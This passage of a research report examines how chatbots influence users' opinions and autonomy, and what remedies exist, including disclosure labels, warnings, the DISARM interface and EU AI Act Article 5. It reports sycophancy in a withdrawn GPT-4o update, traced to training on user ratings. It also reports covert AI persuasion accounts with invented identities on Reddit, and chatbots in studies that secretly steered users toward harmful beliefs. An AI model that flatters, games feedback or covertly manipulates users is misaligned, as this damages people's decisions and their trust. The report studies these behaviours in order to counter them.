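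Chatbots could also be influencing opinion in ways too small or scattered to detect. Suppose an AI campaign moved national opinion by half a percentage point, enough to decide a close election. Pollsters would need about 77,000 people in each of two surveys, one before the campaign and one after, to distinguish that shift from chance, and they still wouldn't know what had caused it. Opinions may also drift back before anyone votes. In the British experiments of 2025, more than half of the chatbots' effect had disappeared after a month. The lack of evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt large, lasting swings in opinion, but hardly any reason to doubt small ones.

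The attention problem limits persuaders who have to find an audience, but it does not protect people from a chatbot they consult by choice. Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media. The users who asked Claude whether to leave a partner had already given it their attention and, often, their trust. Users seem to seek this kind of advice much less often about politics. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, but only 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, at most 25 conversations in a sample of 250,000. More often, people asked where the candidates stood.

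## Single incidents and users' own accounts

Usage records seldom show why a chatbot behaved as it did or what its users thought of it. Companies rarely publicly explain faults in training. OpenAI did so in 2025, after an update to ChatGPT that lasted less than a week.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company tried to reduce the harm by changing the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

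OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, each combining many small changes to training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals covering, for example, correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

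Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Training favours the flattering answer once ratings make up more than a third of the reward, even if nobody intends it to.

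OpenAI had seen cases where a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. Jain and colleagues similarly found that profiles made some models more agreeable and left others unchanged.

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results and a small trial with real users went well, but none of the company's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users seemed to like it. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to earn good ones.

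Williams and colleagues had found the same combination in simulation, where training on ratings produced flattery that standard tests often missed. The GPT-4o update was probably easier to notice than their hardest case, because ordinary users could see the change within days. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, the complaints might have looked like noise.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A blog post, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called this explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's later account is much more detailed, but it doesn't compare models trained with and without the new ratings signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. Neither statement measures how the update affected people's decisions.

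OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to announce even subtle updates. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Its first statement had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. It is unclear whether offering a choice would reduce flattery, since just over half the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison chose the sycophantic chatbot.

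### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users according to Ho (2025), award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members who had not agreed to take part and who, unlike ChatGPT's users, did not know they were talking to a machine.

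The researchers had a separate AI search people's posting histories for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They expected this to make the replies more effective. Some comments also falsely presented the writer as a rape survivor, someone who had worked with trauma patients, or a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. The researchers evidently allowed these identities, although Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* notes that they reviewed the comments before posting them to keep out harmful or unethical content.

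The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. Reports differ on the number of accounts. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media article, gives 34, of which Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21, hiding their posts from other users. That would leave 13, the number in heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*.

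A draft of the study put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured in deltas, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*. There are several reasons to give this figure little weight:

- **The comparison was uneven.** Forum members comment when they feel like it, and some put in little effort. The AI accounts existed to win deltas.
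- **A delta is a crude measure.** It is a public gesture on a forum devoted to changing minds, and it doesn't show how far someone's view moved or whether the change lasted.
- **The figure mixes several causes.** It compares AI with people, so it cannot show what the inferred traits added. Some of the deltas may also have rewarded a false life story.
- **A ratio hides the starting rate.** Six times a small share may still be a small share.

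The invented identities also made some of these comments manipulative, even where the argument was sound. Readers can check a claim about crime statistics, but they have to trust a stranger who describes what surviving a rape taught them, and here that stranger was invented.

The forum's moderators said that the experiment was wrong and broke their rules against undisclosed AI and automated accounts. BGR reports that they filed a complaint with the university and demanded that the results stay unpublished. The moderators had helped more than a dozen academic teams with research, and they pointed out that OpenAI had run an acceptable study on an offline archive of the forum. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

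eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study and said the principal investigator had received a warning.

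Researchers have a scientific reason to conceal AI in such a study, since people argue differently when they think they are talking to a machine. But they can ask for consent without revealing which partners are AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did this when they recruited people to debate a partner who might be human or AI. Such volunteers would be less typical of Reddit users, but they would have agreed to an experiment that might try to persuade them.

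### Do users feel steered?

The best recent survey evidence on this comes from Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*. In May 2026 they surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes, a group that makes up 27% of adults who use the internet. Of these, 24% agreed that they feel pressure to respond in certain ways when they interact with AI, while 58% disagreed. The answers varied a good deal with how often people used chatbots:

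| Share who agreed | A few times a year | A few times a month or week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am true to myself with the AI | 59% | 70% | 82% |
| Our conversations reflect my real values and beliefs | 32% | 53% | 72% |
| I feel pressure to respond in certain ways | 17% | 20% | 31% |
| I sometimes say things because I think the AI expects it | 12% | 19% | 41% |
| I sometimes feel disconnected from who I really am | 16% | 19% | 30% |

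Daily users were more likely to agree with both the reassuring statements and the worrying ones. Frequent use may bring both openness and pressure. Alternatively, daily users may include more people who tend to agree with most survey statements. The least frequent group had only about 80 people, so its figures are rough.

None of these statements is about whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A January 2025 survey of 500 American users came closer. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025), 21% said they had felt manipulated by a language model, 33% that they were becoming too dependent on one for answers, and 23% that they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on one. Even the manipulation figure counts only attempts that people noticed, including clumsy ones that failed, so it misses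 any that succeeded unnoticed.

People also mean different things by "losing control". *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) analyses users' posts and finds that fears about autonomy range from human extinction to embarrassing chats never disappearing. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study of 80,508 Claude users, 21.9% raised concerns about autonomy and agency and 10.8% about sycophancy. Participants were asked how AI might develop in ways that conflict with what they value, so these figures measure worries more than experiences. They were active users who had volunteered, and a version of Claude interviewed them.

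The individual accounts are more informative than the percentages. A student in Japan felt that Claude was deciding the limits of its role, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". A South Korean user who had talked to Claude during a strained period with a friend lost the friendship, and blamed this on not having talked to the friend. But a Ukrainian who cannot speak built a text-to-speech program with Claude's help and can now talk with friends almost in real time. This is a clear gain in autonomy, since the person had long wanted to do it.

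### Keeping one's own judgment

Self-determination theory, an influential psychological theory of motivation, holds that people need autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (being good at what they do) and relatedness (being connected to others). A chatbot can serve one of these needs at the expense of another. Someone who has it rewrite all her emails may do better at work while growing less sure that she could write them herself.

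*Large language models in daily life* (*First Monday*, 2026) uses the theory to interpret written answers from 223 users. They described gains in productivity, creativity and learning, but also self-doubt, guilt and less confidence in their own skills. Many still saw language models as helpful tools that they could do without, and used them in deliberate ways to protect their autonomy and competence.

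Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people about some of these habits. Most of them used chatbots daily. About two thirds said they double-check information before acting on it, and the same share preferred to approve a chatbot's automatic actions in advance. Three quarters said they often asked for a better answer, and nearly as many were comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more reported checking about as much as people who trusted them less (a correlation of 0.01), so checking seems to be more a routine than a sign of suspicion.

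When asked what they always verify, 68% of respondents named factual content, but only 37% named creative ideas. Checking facts would not have helped the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment, because the agent steered them between options that were all defensible.

In the same survey, 78% were satisfied with their chatbots but only 45% felt in control. The two figures come from different questions, so the size of the gap means little. Feeling in control correlated somewhat with being comfortable correcting the chatbot (0.30), but hardly at all with checking its answers (0.06). Checking arguably protects users better, but it may also remind them how often the chatbot could be wrong. Pyae recruited mostly students from technology-oriented online communities and used a single question for most of these topics, so the results may not hold for other users.

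How people use a chatbot may affect whether they feel it weakens their thinking and autonomy. For *When AI Thinks for Us* (2026), Zeineb Farhat interviewed 45 daily ChatGPT users in France, aged 18 to 25, who reported less critical thinking and a loss of autonomy. But those who used it for brainstorming reported more confidence and creativity, according to Notebookcheck. Confident people may be more likely to brainstorm with ChatGPT in the first place, so the interviews cannot show whether brainstorming made them more confident.

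### Delusions that grew in conversation

Some accounts describe far more serious harm. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and says the pattern began before the April update, which made it worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) responded to an article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about users who had spiralled after asking a chatbot questions.

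Clinical reports of such cases can add a diagnosis and a medical history, but like the news stories, they cannot establish whether the chatbot caused the delusion. Someone developing psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night. The conversations then grow along with the delusion, whether or not they cause it. A transcript can show the chatbot agreeing that the neighbours are spies, but not what would have happened if it had disagreed or if the person had never used it. Drugs, lack of sleep and earlier illness may also contribute. Such cases also cannot show how common the problem is, and the rates from usage records include beliefs that people already held.

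A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion could strengthen it or delay treatment, even if the chatbot did not start it. A single well-documented case is reason enough to look for others.

### Feeling in control and being in control

People seem to notice a chatbot's influence most easily when the chatbot takes the initiative. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people spent a month with a chatbot called Day, without knowing at first that it had conversational motives. When it kept asking about their feelings, some felt "pushed". When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they felt it was taking over.

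A user can follow a chatbot's lead without losing control. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) classifies 18.3% of conversational turns as successfully steered by the system and 24.6% as failed attempts, so about 43% of attempts succeeded. By this measure, someone who accepts an offer to put holiday dates in a table has been steered, but has probably lost nothing. Other influence may be harder to see, such as a change in a model's behaviour after an update. OpenAI admitted that it had not actively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

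Yang argues that people who make the final decision about whether to use an AI's work do not necessarily control what that work does. In Yang's experiment, people who sent the substituted letter had pressed the button themselves, but some still wanted to cancel the investment, which their letter had only suspended. Familiarity with AI may not help people judge such situations. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study in which people using AI overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident.

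Users can also overestimate a chatbot's influence on them. A person may feel pressured by a chatbot but ignore it completely, or feel that they have little control while carefully checking everything that matters.

Self-reports are still necessary because autonomy depends partly on what a person values, and transcripts seldom contain that. Self-reports also cover what happens after the conversation ends, such as a friendship ending or a skill returning. For the woman thinking of leaving her job, a record of her conversations could show that the chatbot never mentioned asking for a transfer. She would have to say whether she would have wanted one, and whether she still stands by her decision a year later.

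## Tests of remedies: warnings, controls and legal limits

Suppose the woman from the job example has resigned and fallen into debt, and a chatbot could infer this from her messages. A regulator could forbid the chatbot to make that inference, or forbid only its use to sell her an expensive loan. Alternatively, the company could tell her what the chatbot has inferred and what its goal is, and leave it to her to refuse. Most recent experiments have tested ways of informing the user, probably because a warning is easy to add to an existing chatbot.

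### Limits on the system itself

Users of the main chatbots can already edit or switch off memory, but there is little evidence that doing so protects them from influence. The TalkTuner study measured users' sense of control, not the quality of their decisions. Deleting a chatbot's profile of the user would protect privacy and make it harder to single out a few susceptible users. But it would leave most of the chatbot's persuasive power intact, because profiles added little to persuasion in the large British experiments.

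The European Union's AI Act bans systems that recognise people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore could not legally use a system like Wei and colleagues' headset chatbot to read its staff's mood during a pay negotiation.

Other remedies change how the system uses its inferences about users without changing the inferences themselves. Penalizing a system for changing users' preferences has worked in simulation, but safety training did little to stop Williams and colleagues' chatbot from exploiting gameable users. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study suggests that real people might benefit slightly from a less sycophantic chatbot, but it compared conversational styles and did not test a training method.

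A chatbot can also prompt people to think before they act. In Yang's investment experiment, such prompts reduced the share of people who sent a letter they had asked for by 27 to 41 percentage points. Some of those who held back may have avoided a mistake, but others may only have delayed something they wanted to do. The chatbot was also questioning the user's own decision, so the result does not show whether a pause helps people judge a chatbot's advice.

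### Disclosing what the system is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a position on one of 60 policy issues. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

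Opinions moved 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points when the chatbot's instructions were displayed. Of those who received the AI label, 98% remembered it. It failed because it added no new information, as at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. All participants had also been told that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation, so displaying the instructions reduced persuasion even among people who had reason to expect it. Those who saw the instructions argued back more and judged the campaign's methods less acceptable.

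A much less specific warning may also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's political views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

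"Roughly half" is a less certain figure than that interval suggests. People who weren't warned moved about 8 points, and the warning reduced this by about 2 points on average, or a quarter. The 48% is an average of the percentage reductions for each topic and style of argument, with more weight on the more precise estimates. Some of the movement may also not have been persuasion, because extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, and this was usually the direction in which the chatbot argued.

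It is also unclear whether warned users judge arguments better or resist all of them. A warning that leads someone to ignore a sound argument has not helped them. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but neither team tested its warning on a chatbot giving balanced advice.

### Flagging manipulation during the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface, DISARM, that points out manipulative tactics as they appear. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under a reply shows whether it applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the hidden motive it may serve. A summary keeps count over the whole conversation.

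Researchers tested DISARM on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot secretly steered them towards a harmful belief, for example by nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. On a 100-point scale, people moved 15.3 points towards that belief without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. With DISARM, people also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical. Their intention to act on the advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of the chatbot, and the study did not track what they did afterwards.

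In DISARM, the chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface read this plan. No ordinary product would have this advantage. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). A language model doing the same task hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment therefore shows what accurate flags could do, but a detector that could supply them does not yet exist.

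The opening notice may also account for much of the effect, since Orchinik and Rand reduced persuasion with just a few sentences and no tags. Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so they could not determine whether the detailed explanations were necessary.

Even with the tags on screen, users did not resist at all in 40.5% of their messages. They disputed the chatbot's claims in 28.4% of messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the harmful belief, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

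### A choice with something at stake

Earlier research suggests that changing people's ratings may not change their behaviour. Wei and colleagues note that disclosure often changes how people evaluate AI-generated content more readily than what they select or share. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a similar pattern in a shopping experiment. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored".

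Readers using an ordinary search page chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, even though these books appeared near the top. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. In another group, the researchers warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled each one "Sponsored". These readers still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, which was not a statistically significant drop from 61.2%.

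The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 12 points. Even that would remove less than a third of the gap between 61.2% and the 20% expected by chance, so the label seems to have had less effect than the warnings about political persuasion. One possible reason is that sponsored books were, on average, no worse than the others, so a reader who found one appealing had little reason to refuse it.

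After choosing a book, readers could swap it for a dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment and offered the swap again. In the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade readers, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third, so most of those who had kept it the first time kept it again. The share fell just as much among readers who had seen the labels all along, so the labels evidently didn't include everything those readers wanted to know.

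| Remedy | Awareness | Beliefs or opinions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No clear change | No clear change | Not measured |
| Chatbot's instructions shown (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Stronger sense of a persuasion attempt | Shift fell from 12.6 to 6.3 points | Not measured |
| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Not reported | Shift fell by 48% | One donation choice, not reported separately |
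| DISARM (Smith and colleagues) | Advice seemed more biased | Shift fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points | Only intention to act, which fell |
| "Sponsored" labels and a warning (Salvi and colleagues) | Correct detection rose from 17.9% to 35.1% | Not measured | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, not significant |

### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

Labels leave the decision to the user, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act bans some influence outright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban on harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions:

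- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

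An authority must show all four, along with a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority must again show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision, on the assumption that such people are already less able to protect themselves.

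According to the guidelines, which are not binding, the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. A system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, as the simulated chatbots did. But the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions. The Commission also accepts that tailored manipulation may be hard to judge by its effect on an average person, so authorities can consider its effect on a specific individual.

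### A loan for someone in debt

Suppose a budgeting app's chatbot infers from a woman's messages that she is in debt and afraid of losing her flat. It tells her that most people in her position take a €6,000 loan from the app's partner and that the offer ends tonight. Both statements are false. The chatbot also does not mention the 40% interest or the app's commission, and she signs the loan agreement.

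The company has put the system into service, and the chatbot has deceived her. If she would have refused the loan had she been given accurate information, the deception has distorted her decision. A loan on these terms could also do her serious financial harm, so Article 5(1)(a) probably applies. But the guidelines recommend using 5(1)(b) when a system targets people because of their situation, which can include temporary over-indebtedness.

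If the chatbot in the example had exploited her loneliness instead of her debt, 5(1)(b) would not apply, because the Commission regards loneliness as something anyone may experience. An authority would have to rely on 5(1)(a). If the chatbot had sold her a €12 book, the harm would almost certainly be too small for either ban. The chatbots in the book experiment would probably fall outside both bans for the same reason, although they more than doubled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. EU consumer law might still apply, since it does not require significant harm.

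It would also be hard to prove what she would have done otherwise. In the book experiment, the sales talk raised sponsored choices from about 27 to 61 in every 100, but nobody can tell which of the 61 readers would have chosen differently without it. The guidelines ease this problem by requiring only a plausible link, so a company's own tests of which messages sell the most loans could become evidence against it.

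Because Article 5 focuses on harm, it only partly protects autonomy. For example, the Commission excludes from the ban a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefits to their health outweigh the discomfort. But the chatbot still influences people in a way they cannot inspect, which would count as manipulation under most philosophical definitions.

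### Enforcement and companion chatbots

The bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission's AI Office and national authorities now enforce the bans, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Member states had until August 2025 to appoint their authorities, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only eight of 27 countries on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) explains that authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. After four months of enforcement, authorities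 and courts have had little time to settle what counts as significant harm from a conversation.

The Commission's report also considers AI companions and chatbots for mental health support. It concludes that the most harmful ones may already fall under Article 5, and that the Commission should monitor the rest and collect more evidence. Companions that recognise emotions may count as high-risk systems, which must meet stricter requirements. But the EU has postponed those requirements until December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

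In the United States, a federal bill called the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act would regulate companion chatbots as a type of product, with the aim of protecting children from harmful ones. It was still a bill when Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported on it early that year. Under a law of this kind, an authority mainly has to establish what the product is and who uses it, which is much easier than proving that a chatbot distorted a decision and caused significant harm. But such a law may do nothing for adults who are just as attached to a chatbot. It may also miss general assistants that users have turned into companions, as some people did with Claude.

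### How tight should the limits be?

A chatbot needs much the same information to help someone as to exploit them. If the law barred the budgeting app from inferring that the woman was in debt, its chatbot could neither target her with the loan nor warn her against it. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) make a similar case against restricting emotional conversation for everyone. They cite research in which companion chatbots supported isolated people and, in some documented cases, reduced suicidal thoughts among students. They also expect users who lost this support would often move to less supervised systems instead of finding human help.

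Xu and colleagues are equally critical of rules that protect only listed groups. They imagine a user who is 78, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which group's rules should apply. Someone may also become vulnerable after a divorce or a diagnosis without joining any listed group. Xu and colleagues would keep age as a reason for extra care with children, but would otherwise judge each situation by the user's condition, the subject, how the relationship is developing and the product's design.

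This fits the evidence better than a fixed list, but a chatbot can detect that someone is gradually replacing friends with it only by tracking her conversations over weeks. Xu and colleagues do not want systems to diagnose users or classify them permanently, yet a chatbot that keeps no record between sessions would miss the pattern that worries them most. Their remedy therefore relies on a detailed user model, which an unscrupulous company could also use to sell her things.

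Help can be hard to distinguish from manipulation, but the Commission's guidelines offer some criteria. Persuasion involves open aims and accurate information, and it leaves people free to decide. Manipulation usually relies on hidden methods and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. In one of the Commission's examples, a company analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them better. In another, a company does so secretly and offers products at higher prices when customers are most likely to buy. Both companies could have the same user model, so the distinction depends on how openly they use it and for whose benefit.

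The book experiment suggests a more practical test. A company could tell a sample of its users how the system influenced a choice they made, then ask whether they stand by it. This would catch some manipulation that nobody had noticed, but it could miss other cases, since people may defend a choice because they have already made it or because the system has changed what they want.

Warnings and labels are less restrictive than bans, but people may stop noticing them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise this possibility, as do Smith and colleagues, and neither study lasted longer than one conversation. A disclosure also depends on the company telling the truth, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

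A more basic limitation is that all these disclosures, when they worked, did so by revealing a chatbot's hidden goal. Many of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude had asked for the scripts it wrote, so there was no hidden goal to reveal. They already knew that the chatbot was writing their messages, so a notice would have added nothing. They could see the influence and refuse it, but they preferred to let the chatbot decide.

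Only the chatbot's behaviour can protect these users. Before writing the script, it could ask what the user wants to say, or offer two versions that commit her to different things. Smith and colleagues argue that a manipulative system should change its behaviour when a user objects, for instance by presenting the other side, so that users do not have to keep defending themselves. But a user who is content to defer will not object, so the chatbot would have to interrupt her without being asked. As in Yang's experiment, such interruptions would also stop some people from doing what they had already decided to do.
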